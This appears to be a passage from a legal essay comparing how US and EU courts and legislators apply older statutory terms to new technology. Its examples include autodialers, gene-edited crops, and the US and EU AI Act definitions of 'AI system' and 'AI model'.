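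A fixed meaning can still cover new things. In *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018), the Court considered whether a 1937 tax on railway workers' "money remuneration" applied to stock options. Gorsuch wrote for a majority of five that "money" in 1937 meant a medium of exchange, which excluded stock. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in dissent that ideas of money change and employers might one day pay people in Bitcoin. Gorsuch replied that "money" in the statute must always mean a medium of exchange, but what serves as one may depend on the facts of the day.

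The distinction between a new meaning and a new application is easier to state than to apply. Block's *Is the New Prime Pill Even More Bitter* discussed two colleagues' fear that a superficial use of the *New Prime* rule would weaken Title VII, the 1964 law against discrimination at work. A year later, in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court assumed the 1964 meaning of "sex" and held that the law protects gay and transgender workers. The three dissenters also relied on the 1964 meaning but reached the opposite result, so judges can evidently follow the rule and still disagree.

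Judges give a term of art the meaning it has in the relevant trade rather than its ordinary meaning. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), Corning had paid male night inspectors more than the women who did the same work by day. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for jobs done under similar "working conditions", and Corning argued that night work was a different condition, as an ordinary reader might agree. In industrial relations, though, the phrase referred to physical surroundings and hazards, not the time of day. Congress had taken the wording from job evaluation plans, including one that Corning's representative had described to a committee, so the Court used the industry's meaning and ruled against Corning.

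*Corning Glass* helps courts interpret AI terms only if the field had a settled usage when the legislature adopted the word. It also doesn't update a statute when research usage changes, because courts normally apply the trade meaning the word had at enactment.

### Facebook v. Duguid

The Supreme Court tested these limits in a case about telephone equipment. In 1991 telemarketers used machines that generated phone numbers at random or in sequence. Such a machine might call a hospital's emergency line, or ring every line in an office at once because businesses often had consecutive numbers. Congress responded with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which forbids most calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system" unless the recipient has consented. The Act defines this as equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator",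 and then dial them.

Telemarketers later found it cheaper to call people from lists of likely customers. Predictive diallers called the numbers on these lists and estimated when a human agent would be free to talk. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission, which administers the Act, decided that it covered these machines too. The Commission restated this broad view in 2015, but a federal appeals court set the newer ruling aside in 2018 because it could have classified every smartphone as an autodialler.

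Facebook's system sent a text message when someone tried to log in to an account from an unfamiliar device. According to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account, received these alerts, couldn't get them to stop, and brought a class action. Facebook's system stored his number and sent messages to it automatically, but did not use a number generator to do so.

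The case depended on which verbs the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" modified. If it modified only "produce", any machine that stored numbers and dialled them was an autodialler, and Duguid could continue his lawsuit. If it also modified "store", Facebook's system fell outside the law. Appeals courts had split over the question (Levenson, 2021, *Supreme Court Sides with Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban*), and in 2020 Amy Coney Barrett, then an appeals judge, called the wording "enough to make a grammarian throw down her pen".

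On 1 April 2021, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor held that the qualifier applied to both verbs. This reading fitted the comma and the problem Congress had in mind in 1991. Duguid's reading would have covered almost any modern mobile phone and exposed its owner to damages of at least $500 per unlawful call. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rules for Facebook in dispute over texts* reports that seven justices joined her. Justice Samuel Alito accepted the result but disputed how much weight to give the "series-qualifier canon", a convention that a modifier at the end of a list applies to the whole list. Duguid had warned of a flood of unwanted calls, but Sotomayor answered that the Court could not rewrite the statute to suit modern technology.

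Under the ruling, most equipment that calls or texts people from a stored list falls outside the definition. In *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, Shanor called the technology that the definition still covered obsolescent.

The industry had moved to different machines, but the words in the definition had kept their meanings. Engineers in 2021 understood "random number generator" much as Congress had. The justices could choose only between a reading that missed most of the new machines and one that also covered ordinary phones. Neither reading matched what Congress would probably have wanted in 2021, but courts can't write a new definition.

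Levenson expected far fewer class actions after the ruling. Lawyers for consumers then relied on a footnote in the ruling suggesting that a dialler might use a random number generator to decide the order in which it called a list. In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected this argument and held that a machine meets the definition only if it generates the telephone numbers themselves. Florida's legislature acted faster than Congress, with a law that covered automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers from July 2021. The law led to so many lawsuits that legislators narrowed it in 2023, partly by changing "or" to "and".

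The 1991 Act also restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Unlike the Act's technique-specific phrase, which did not cover later techniques, this wording is general enough to cover technology developed since. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote in the primary. The Commission ruled the next month that a voice made with AI is "artificial". Congress could not have foreseen voice cloning in 1991, but few people would deny that a cloned voice is artificial.

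The Commission's rulings now carry less weight, however, because of *Loper Bright* and a June 2025 Supreme Court decision that trial judges need not follow the Commission's interpretations of this Act. A month after that decision, a judge in Illinois held that a text message isn't a "telephone call" under one of the Act's provisions, because text messaging didn't exist in 1991. Other judges disagreed. The parties in *Duguid* had assumed that texts counted.

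### Autonomous concepts in EU law

The Court of Justice can't rely on a dictionary in the same way, because EU laws have 24 equally authentic language versions and apply in countries with different legal traditions. Unless an EU law refers to national law for the meaning of a term, the Court normally treats the term as an autonomous concept, with one meaning throughout the EU that judges work out from the law's wording, context and purpose. In *CILFIT* (1982) the Court added that judges should consider how EU law has evolved by the time they apply a provision, whereas American judges following *New Prime* would look to the date of enactment.

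The autonomous meaning of a term in EU law can change when scientific knowledge does. An EU directive of 1998 prohibits patents on industrial uses of "human embryos" without defining them. In *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice read the term broadly to protect human dignity. It included unfertilised eggs that scientists had stimulated to divide, because it understood that they could begin to develop into a human being. Three years later, in *International Stem Cell*, the Court read the term with the same purpose but held that such an egg is not an embryo if current science shows that it can't develop into a human being by itself.

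### Gene editing under a 2001 definition

The EU's directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) produced a much larger dispute. The directive, adopted in 2001, requires anyone who wants to release a GMO into the environment to obtain authorisation after a risk assessment, and it imposes labelling, tracing and monitoring duties. It defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material "has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally". An annex exempts several techniques, including mutagenesis.

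Mutagenesis changes an organism's DNA without inserting DNA from another species. For decades plant breeders did this by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the few that had useful mutations. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which scientists developed after 2001, let breeders change the DNA at a chosen place. Biologists call both methods mutagenesis.

The French small farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other associations challenged a French rule that exempted every kind of mutagenesis. They argued that herbicide-resistant varieties made with the new techniques posed the same dangers as plants with foreign genes. France's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice what the exemption covered.

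Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the judges independently, thought that the mutagenesis exemption covered gene editing. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-528/16* (2018), he argued that "mutagenesis" should include whatever techniques people understand it to include at the relevant time. He found no sign that legislators had meant to exempt only the methods of 2001. His one condition came from the annex, which excludes techniques that use recombinant nucleic acid molecules or certain other GMOs. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that interpretation "must be dynamic" and rejected tying words like "vehicle" to the circumstances in which they were enacted.

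The judges disagreed in July 2018. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) sets out their reasoning in three steps:

- Mutagenesis alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally, so even plants bred with radiation are GMOs within the definition.
- The exemption applies only to techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record.
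- Newer techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes, because they can have the same effects and can produce new varieties far faster than the old methods. Exempting them would undermine the directive's aim of preventing harm and its precautionary principle, under which authorities may act before science has settled whether something is dangerous.

The Court took the limit on the exemption from a recital about conventional use and long safety records, since the annex's list just says "mutagenesis". Recitals can't override a binding provision, so the ruling is defensible only if the listed word was ambiguous, and Bobek had shown how natural the broader reading was.

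A dynamic reading of the exemption would have freed gene-edited plants from the GMO rules. The Court instead read the exemption for its purpose, which effectively limited it to the methods breeders already used in 2001. An American court might have reached much the same result by looking for the meaning at enactment. Purposive interpretation therefore does not necessarily bring legal terms closer to scientific usage.

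### The scientists' objections and the legislature's reply

Many biologists were appalled by the ruling. The Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson, who had a gene-edited cabbage in his garden, wondered whether he had to remove it. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he told *Nature* (quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2018). In the Royal Society's *Statement on the European Court of Justice's ruling* (2018), John Skehel argued that the law should regulate the trait a breeder introduces rather than the process.

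Jansson's complaint shows that the ruling made no sense as a description of a cabbage. It is a weaker criticism of the legal reasoning, because the Court was partly concerned with how many new varieties breeders might release, which cannot be determined by examining a single plant.

In November 2018 the European Commission's own Group of Chief Scientific Advisors also issued a statement, *A Scientific Perspective on the Regulatory Status of Products*. Research Professional News reported that the advisers found the GMO rules "no longer fit for purpose" and concluded that they should reflect current knowledge. Testbiotech, an institute critical of genetic engineering, said many of the advisers' arguments were insufficiently science-based and closer to politics. A year after the ruling, 126 research institutes asked the newly elected Parliament and the Commission to reconsider the law, according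 to the John Innes Centre's *European science community urges rethink on gene editing*.

Courts could in theory have relaxed the rule themselves. The law firm Bristows, in *Are organisms that are the product of mutagenesis subject to the GMO*, asked whether new techniques would become exempt once they had a long enough safety record. In a second case in 2023, the Court exempted some laboratory uses of the older, random methods. But breeders could hardly build a safety record for gene-edited crops in Europe while the GMO rules discouraged them from planting any.

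The legislature took nearly eight years to respond. In 2019, national governments, acting through the Council, asked the Commission for a study. The study, published in 2021, concluded that the GMO rules didn't suit these plants and were hard to enforce, because laboratory tests can't tell an edited plant from a conventionally bred one with the same DNA sequence. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) followed on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the judgment. Until then, the old rules cover gene-edited plants.

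The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, the insertion of genetic material that conventional breeders could also have used, and sorts them into two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones and are exempt from the GMO rules once an authority has verified their status. In a category 1 plant made by targeted mutagenesis, each change may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, but may delete any number. The plant may have at most three such changes in each protein-coding sequence and at most 20 overall per copy of its genome, so a plant with two copies can have 40. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide can't qualify for category 1. These and all other covered plants that don't qualify fall into category 2 and stay under the GMO rules, with some adjustments.

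The breeding technique still decides whether a plant can enter the new system, and animals and microorganisms remain under the old one. The law firm Osborne Clarke is therefore only partly right to describe this as a move towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by how breeders made them. The legislature also did not change the 2001 definition of a GMO. A category 1 plant is by definition still a "genetically modified plant", and organic farmers may not use it, but most of the consequences of that label no longer apply.

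The drafters combined several of the approaches to drift by naming techniques, setting numerical limits, and letting the Commission adapt the equivalence criteria through delegated acts as science advances. Some practical details are still missing, including rules on what evidence breeders must submit. Under its *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the European Commission plans to adopt these rules in early 2028, only months before the regulation applies.

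### Why the two cases came out differently

In *Duguid* the court read an old law to exclude new machines, while in *Confédération paysanne* the court read one to include new techniques. The wording of the laws probably mattered at least as much as American literalism and European attention to purpose. Congress had defined an autodialler by a component that later machines did not need. The EU had defined a GMO by a very general result and had named techniques in the exemptions. If the directive had defined GMOs by the insertion of foreign DNA, the EU court would have struggled to include gene editing, whatever the law's purpose. American officials had no trouble applying the term "artificial voice" to AI.

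The legislatures also responded differently. Congress has not changed the autodialler definition since 2021, whereas the EU has rewritten its rules for edited plants. One likely reason is that those hurt by the GMO ruling were better placed to seek a new law. They were plant breeders and research institutes, with a strong interest in changing the rules and easy access to the Commission. *Duguid* did a little harm to each of millions of phone users, and businesses that call people from lists were content with it. If this pattern is general, legislatures are more likely to act when a court leaves new technology inside an old law than when it leaves it outside, at least where companies bear the duties. Two cases can't establish that, and Florida's quick action on behalf of phone users counts against it.

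Each court decided which side would have to ask the legislature to change the old law, but neither gave it a sensible scope for new technology.

### Older words and AI definitions

The best-known AI rulings of 2025 interpreted words in older laws, not statutory definitions of AI. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided that a machine can't be an "author" under the US Copyright Act of 1976. The Act doesn't define "author", but the judges pointed out that it ties copyright to an author's lifespan, heirs and signature, none of which a machine has.

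In November 2025, trial courts in London and Munich considered whether an AI model contains copies of the works in its training data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the London judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" under a 1988 British law. But she held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because it didn't store the photographs it was trained on. A week later, the Munich judges held that OpenAI's models did contain reproductions of German song lyrics, because the models had memorised the lyrics and could output them. The models and the evidence were different, so the rulings don't directly conflict. Both courts had to decide what had happened inside a model before they could apply a word that legislators had chosen with books and discs in mind.

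Courts will eventually have to interpret newer terms too, and existing rules allow some predictions. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and by 2028 every researcher calls the result a frontier model. A judge who followed *Digital Realty* and *Duguid* would exclude that model if its own training used fewer operations, and would still cover an outdated model whose training used more. California's judges have their own rules of interpretation and may give more weight to purpose, but they could not use purpose to change the 10^26 threshold. The Court of Justice would have the same difficulty with the 10^25 threshold in the AI Act.

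Lawyers would argue more about the words around the number than about the number itself. For instance, if a company used a large model to write training data for a small one, a regulator could claim that the larger model's operations were part of "training" the smaller one. A judge might then ask, as in *Corning Glass*, how engineers used the word when the legislature passed the law, and expert witnesses would probably disagree about the answer.

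An undefined word would give judges more freedom. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles some people affected by a high-risk system's decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the Act does not define "explanation". Many AI researchers regard a chart that ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its output as an explanation. The Court of Justice would probably treat the word as an autonomous concept and ask whether the chart helps the person understand and challenge the decision. It took that approach to a similar phrase in data protection law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

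An American court interpreting the same word in a federal statute would start with its ordinary meaning at enactment. The developer could argue that "explanation" is a term of art and that the chart meets the technical definition. This argument would be weak if the statute gave the right to loan applicants or job seekers, because a legislature writing for the general public is unlikely to have adopted a research usage, and researchers don't agree on one. Both courts might therefore reject the chart. They would differ more if public expectations of an explanation later changed, since the European judges could take that change into account, while the American judges would have to present it as a new application of the old meaning.

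## Whether a broad definition of AI keeps up with the field

Judges can apply an old law to new technology more easily when its wording is general, and "AI" is among the most general terms in AI law. The leading definitions name no technique, so they are a good test of whether technology-neutral wording lasts. Such a definition could fail by missing new systems that everybody in the field calls AI, or by leaving people unsure which older and simpler software it covers. Older software has caused a great deal of trouble so far, much more than new systems have.

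### From a textbook to two laws

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces most official definitions to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the OECD's definition to a textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The textbook describes an agent that perceives its surroundings through sensors, works out what to do, and acts through actuators such as motors.

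OECD experts adapted this picture in 2019, defining an AI system as a machine-based system that influences its environment by making recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives. The system perceives real or virtual environments, abstracts its perceptions into models "manually or automatically", and uses the models to formulate options.

This wording already fit credit scoring poorly. Sun and colleagues point out that, on a strict reading, a program that calculates a credit score isn't an AI system by itself, because the actuator is the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan. The OECD's diagram allowed for human actuators, so the "AI system" would be the program and the employee together, which is not what most people mean by AI.

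Congress adapted the OECD's text in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 and is the source of section 9401(3). It kept the references to perceiving and abstracting, but whereas the OECD's models could be made by hand or automatically, Congress mentioned only models made "in an automated manner". A traditional expert system, which applies rules that specialists have dictated, therefore fits the OECD's definition better than the American one. Congress probably didn't intend that phrase to settle whether expert systems count as AI, but a careful lawyer could rely on it.

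The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered software that generates outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, if its developers had used a technique listed in Annex I. The annex had three groups: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a mixed group of statistical, search and optimisation methods. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) recount in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* that critics objected mainly to how much conventional software this would cover. The Council's compromise draft replaced the annex with two recitals and listed logistic regression, a common statistical method, as a form of machine learning. The final Act includes neither that annex nor the reference to logistic regression.

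In November 2023, while EU negotiators were finishing their work, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. Under the new definition, a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", its outputs include content, and its objectives may be implicit. The EU adopted nearly the same words, but it had also influenced the OECD. Sun and colleagues note that the OECD wanted its revision to support alignment with EU rules. The Commission had also included "content" in its proposal more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

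The US and EU definitions now compare as follows.

| Element | US Code, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations or decisions | outputs "such as" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| How the system works | perceives environments, abstracts its perceptions into models automatically, uses the models to formulate options | infers from its input how to generate outputs |
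| Autonomy | no mention | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | no mention | possible but not necessary |

The American text derives from the OECD's 2019 wording and the European text from its 2023 wording, so a lawyer who says that a statute uses "the OECD definition" needs to specify the version.

The American definition does not mention content, but it still covers generative AI, even though Congress wrote it before ChatGPT. This argument depends on how the software works as well as on the plain words. A chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) accept that content can be understood technically as a sequence of predictions. President Biden's 2023 order also treated generative AI as AI while borrowing section 9401(3) unchanged.

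The American wording, "human-defined objectives", would still cover a system that picks up an aim nobody chose, as long as people had also given it some objective, which they nearly always have. The EU wording covers such a system directly, because implicit objectives can arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment. The textbook picture of an agent fits the field better now than when most AI software sorted or recommended things, because companies now sell AI agents that perceive, plan and act.

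### Human likeness and dollar-store calculators

Governments did not always define AI by what it does. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared published policy documents with the answers of AI researchers surveyed in May and July 2019. In one survey, 98 researchers rated how far six technologies relied on AI, including binoculars, licence-plate readers and Apple's voice assistant Siri, and could add their own definition of AI. In the other, 86 researchers chose among ready-made definitions. Of the participants, 68% reported extensive experience in AI research or development, and 78% called their own work "very related" to developing AI.

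The researchers preferred definitions based on technical function, while the policy documents tended to compare machines with human thinking and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on human likeness described hypothetical machines better than software already in use, so regulators might overlook existing software. They cite earlier research in which city employees did not count licence-plate readers as AI. They also cite Latanya Sweeney's classification of 996 research works cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook. About 99% of these works aimed for ideal thinking or behaviour, judged by a standard of correctness, rather than imitation of people.

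Legal definitions have since moved closer to the researchers' view. Neither section 9401(3) nor Article 3(1) mentions human intelligence, although Congress had included systems designed "to think or act like a human" in a defence act as recently as 2018. The surveys are now mainly a record of opinion in 2019, before human-like chatbots became common products.

Functional wording can make a definition of AI too broad. If a definition requires only a machine that turns an input into an output for some purpose, a calculator can qualify. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wayne Law Review, 2025), Weitzel analysed 100 definitions from regulations, legislation, national strategies and international agreements in 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would treat a dollar-store calculator as AI, and a third did not define AI at all.

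Weitzel concludes that most of the definitions show a lack of basic understanding of the technology, which may be too harsh. The calculator test shows what a definition's words could cover, not how any regulator has applied them, and a national strategy may impose no duties. The other terms in a law may also exclude calculators. Still, a definition that covers calculators can't by itself separate AI from other software, and the drafters of the AI Act wanted theirs to do so at least in part.

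### What the Commission leaves out

The word "infers" in Article 3(1) largely determines which systems count as AI. It already had at least two technical meanings, as Poretschkin and Naeven explain. Statisticians infer facts about a population from a sample, and machine-learning engineers use "inference" for running a trained model. Recital 12 of the Act gives the word a broader meaning that includes a system's capability to derive models or algorithms from data. The European Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the phase in which developers build a system, whereas an engineer using the word in the usual way would take it to mean the phase in which the trained model is run.

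The Commission published its non-binding guidelines on 6 February 2025 and issued them formally on 29 July. They divide the definition into seven elements, several of which exclude very little and so leave plenty of room for new technology. A system that generates its output by itself has enough autonomy, even if a person types in the data. Adaptiveness is optional, because under Article 3(1) a system "may" exhibit it. "Machine-based" covers quantum computers and biological systems that can compute.

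At the other end, the European Commission excludes four kinds of software:

- Systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation. Its examples include machine learning that approximates cloud physics in a weather forecast or allocates a satellite's bandwidth.
- Basic data processing, such as database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and charts of past sales.
- Classical heuristics, or practical methods for finding approximate solutions. The example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula.
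- Simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

Some of these exclusions would surprise a researcher. AI textbooks teach minimax, the chess program's method, as a standard AI technique. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the approaches that enable inference, but exclude the chess program a few pages later.

The guidelines concede that simple prediction systems may technically rely on machine learning, but exclude them because of their performance, a criterion Article 3(1) doesn't mention. They also treat long-established use as a possible sign that a system does only basic data processing. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called this reasoning "bizarre" and argued that a system's age should be irrelevant.

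Krafft and colleagues quote the AI pioneer John McCarthy's complaint that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The Commission has come close to making this a legal test. If regulators applied it, the definition would shrink every year as techniques became familiar. Nobody wants to exclude neural networks, yet banks have used them to read handwritten cheques since the 1990s.

### One credit score, built two ways

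The most disputed exclusion concerns logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event. For a loan, the formula is:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are facts about the applicant, such as income and the number of late payments. A computer calculates the values of b, w₁, w₂ and so on that best fit the record of past loans. Machine-learning courses often teach the method early, and banks have used it for decades.

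Banks usually convert the result into a scorecard. One in Poretschkin and Naeven's paper subtracts 3 points for a monthly income of 4,000 and 13 for a single payment between 30 and 59 days late. It adds 3 points for an income of 8,000 and 8 for having no such late payments. An applicant with the higher income and no such late payments therefore scores 27 points more than one with the lower income and a late payment. Every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment on the paper's scale, so if the two are otherwise alike, the first applicant's odds of repayment are 2^(27/20), or about 2.5, times as high.

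To find out where inference occurs, Poretschkin and Naeven sort techniques by how much the data decide:

- Level 0: people fix every rule.
- Level 1: people fix the formula, and the data set the numbers in it.
- Level 2: the data also choose among options that people have listed, such as which variables to use.
- Level 3: the data build the structure itself, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree.
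- Level 4: the data also shape the features the model works with, as in a neural network.

They then built two scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Both used logistic regression, and for ethical reasons both ignored age and number of dependants. For the automated scorecard, a decision-tree algorithm divided incomes and other figures into bands at the cut-off points that best separated people who defaulted from people who didn't. Another algorithm added variables one at a time until the improvement became too small. For the hand-built scorecard, people used tables of default rates to set the bands and select the variables, and the computer only fitted the final numbers.

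The two scorecards performed almost equally well. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the automated scorecard ranked them correctly about 85.2% of the time and the hand-built one about 85.0%. For minor late payments, both had effectively the same bands. But if a whole system takes the level of its most data-driven part, the automated scorecard is at level 3 and the hand-built one is at level 1.

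Whether either is an AI system depends on paragraph 42 of the guidelines. It excludes systems used to "accelerate and approximate" traditional optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression", on the grounds that these systems have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. This contradicts Recital 12, which says that the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing. The paragraph also misclassifies logistic regression, which is a model rather than an optimisation method. A computer fits it by optimisation, as it does nearly every machine-learning model.

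If paragraph 42 excludes regression in general, the Act does not cover the hand-built scorecard but probably covers the automated one. If fitting numbers to data counts as deriving a model from data, the Act covers both. The ICCL reaches the second result for a different reason. It reads the paragraph as applying only to systems that speed up calculations, which the guidelines distinguish from systems that adjust their "decision making models", as a credit scorer does.

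The first reading is a problem for anyone who wants neutral wording to treat equivalent products equally. The two scorecards do the same job, and an applicant could not tell them apart by their points. Their legal status would differ only because of how somebody chose the income bands. A bank could also leave the Act's scope by having its staff do by hand what software had done.

### The argument over regression

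The definition matters to banks because the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act include AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. According to DLA Piper (2026), draft guidelines from 2026 define these two uses separately. Neither use is high-risk unless the software is an AI system. If a private bank is already using a scorecard when the high-risk rules begin to apply, that scorecard is exempt until the bank significantly changes its design, so the dispute is mostly about future scorecards.

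Banks began lobbying as soon as negotiators had agreed on the Act. In the *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (EBF, 2024), the European Banking Federation and other financial groups sought to protect scores based on "traditional and straightforward" statistics, which they took to include decision trees as well as logistic regression. In December 2024, *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Commission had told member states it considered regression techniques to be AI. Two months later, *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression was holding up the guidelines on the definition. The guidelines appeared the next day, and *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI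 system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they left logistic regression out.

The matter remained open. On 23 April, the German Banking Industry Committee, writing for about 2,500 banks and insurers in *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), expressed concern that the AI Office might be reconsidering. On 5 May, German insurers warned in an email, *KI-Verordnung* (2026), that the Commission intended to classify linear and logistic regression as AI. On 8 June, Germany's association of actuaries, DAV (2026), still found considerable room for interpretation. No revised guidelines seem to have appeared since.

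The German Banking Industry Committee argues that a stand-alone regression has a fixed structure and that anyone can trace how each variable affects the result. It adds that banks already validate and monitor such models under financial regulation, so including them in the definition of AI would duplicate those rules. The committee accepts that a regression can be part of an AI system if other components keep changing the variables or the logic around it. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, adds that regression models do not change after deployment.

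Most of this argument is weak as a reading of Article 3(1). The article doesn't require a system to be opaque or to change after deployment, and many neural networks don't change after deployment. The committee also says the definition excludes classical expert systems in health insurance, although the European Commission gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI. The argument is stronger as one about purpose, since the Act is supposed to concentrate on risk. But the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk because a score can determine whether someone gets a loan or a home, and a transparent scorecard can do that as easily as a neural network.

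The case reflects poorly on neutral drafting. Between 2021 and 2026, the Commission included statistical methods in its proposal, told governments that regression was AI, and then published guidelines that appear to exclude it. Technical progress can't explain the shift, because logistic regression is decades old and did not change in that period. A list of techniques would have covered far too much ordinary software, but a bank could have looked up regression in it. Without the list, officials decided a large part of the Act's effect on lending in an internal argument, and they may still decide it differently.

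### How the meaning of "AI model" moved

AI laws also distinguish an AI system from an AI model, and research usage has shifted much further on this distinction. Sun and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, selected from 896 academic records from 2012 onwards, and over 80 official and policy documents, such as laws and technical standards. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, with some double counting.

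In Russell and Norvig's textbook, a model is an agent's knowledge of how the world works. The agent uses the model to estimate what it can't observe, such as whether food is decaying in a closed fridge, but another part of the agent decides what to do. The OECD followed this usage in 2019, describing a model as an "actionable representation" of a system's environment and using a separate term, "operational logic", for whatever turns inputs into recommendations or decisions.

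In 2022 the OECD simplified its framework. The text still described an AI model as a representation, but the diagram now showed the model where the operational logic had been. By 2024 the OECD was describing an AI model as a core component that a system uses to make inferences from inputs. It also kept the older sense, and Sun and colleagues list five different descriptions of a model in the same document.

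The OECD had good reason to change its meaning of "model". Some systems learn directly which actions bring rewards, without representing their environment. Language models also fit the old meaning badly. Developers train them to imitate a huge collection of text, then to be helpful and polite. This second stage makes a language model a less faithful representation of the original text, but people don't consider it any less of a model.

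The shift matters because the AI Act gives some duties to providers of general-purpose models and others to providers and deployers of systems. If a model only represents the world, the company that built the decision-making part around it looks responsible for what the product decides, rather than the model's developer, who looks responsible if the model makes the inferences. The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition, and the Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" alone.

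US law once defined an AI model, through Biden's executive order, as a component of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. The definition lapsed when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Sun and colleagues incorrectly date this to 2024.

The boundary can affect criminal liability. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components the developers had added around the model had drawn out the obscene replies.

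Sun and colleagues propose a boundary between model and system for today's neural networks. They define the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system as one or more models together with an interface and the configuration that connects them. A chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives it, is part of the system, so rewriting the prompt changes only the system, while retraining the parameters changes the model. This boundary would settle many disputes about who modified what, but not about who is to blame when a prompt brings out behaviour that the model learned in training.

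Sun and colleagues make their proposed definition clear by giving up neutrality. They admit that it is much narrower and less future-proof than a general definition, so they pair it with a general one to guide later updates.

### What the 2026 amendment left alone

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left the definition of "AI system" unchanged and added no definition of "AI model", so it didn't resolve either problem. It did rewrite the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Features that serve only convenience or efficiency don't count unless their failure would endanger people. The amendment also defined two categories of smaller company.

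The new Annex XIV brings back a list of techniques, with codes for symbolic AI and expert systems, for machine learning by type of data, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", a term the Act doesn't define. The codes specify which systems an outside assessor is competent to certify, so they don't affect what counts as AI. The Commission may revise them by delegated act. Legislators evidently thought a list was useful for assigning assessors and safe enough for officials to update, but didn't want one in the definition itself.

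EU lawmakers reopened the AI Act two years after it entered into force, when AI agents had become common, and saw no need to change Article 3(1) to cover them. This is fairly good evidence that the broad wording keeps up with the field, though weaker than it would be for an older text, because negotiators finished the definition a year after ChatGPT appeared. Section 9401(3) has faced a harder test, since Congress wrote it before ChatGPT and has not needed to amend it to cover chatbots.

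### What would settle the question

A broad definition would most clearly fail to keep up with the field if its wording forced a court or regulator to exclude a system that researchers agree is AI. This does not seem to have happened in the EU or the United States. The definition would also have failed if a legislature amended it to cover a new technique.

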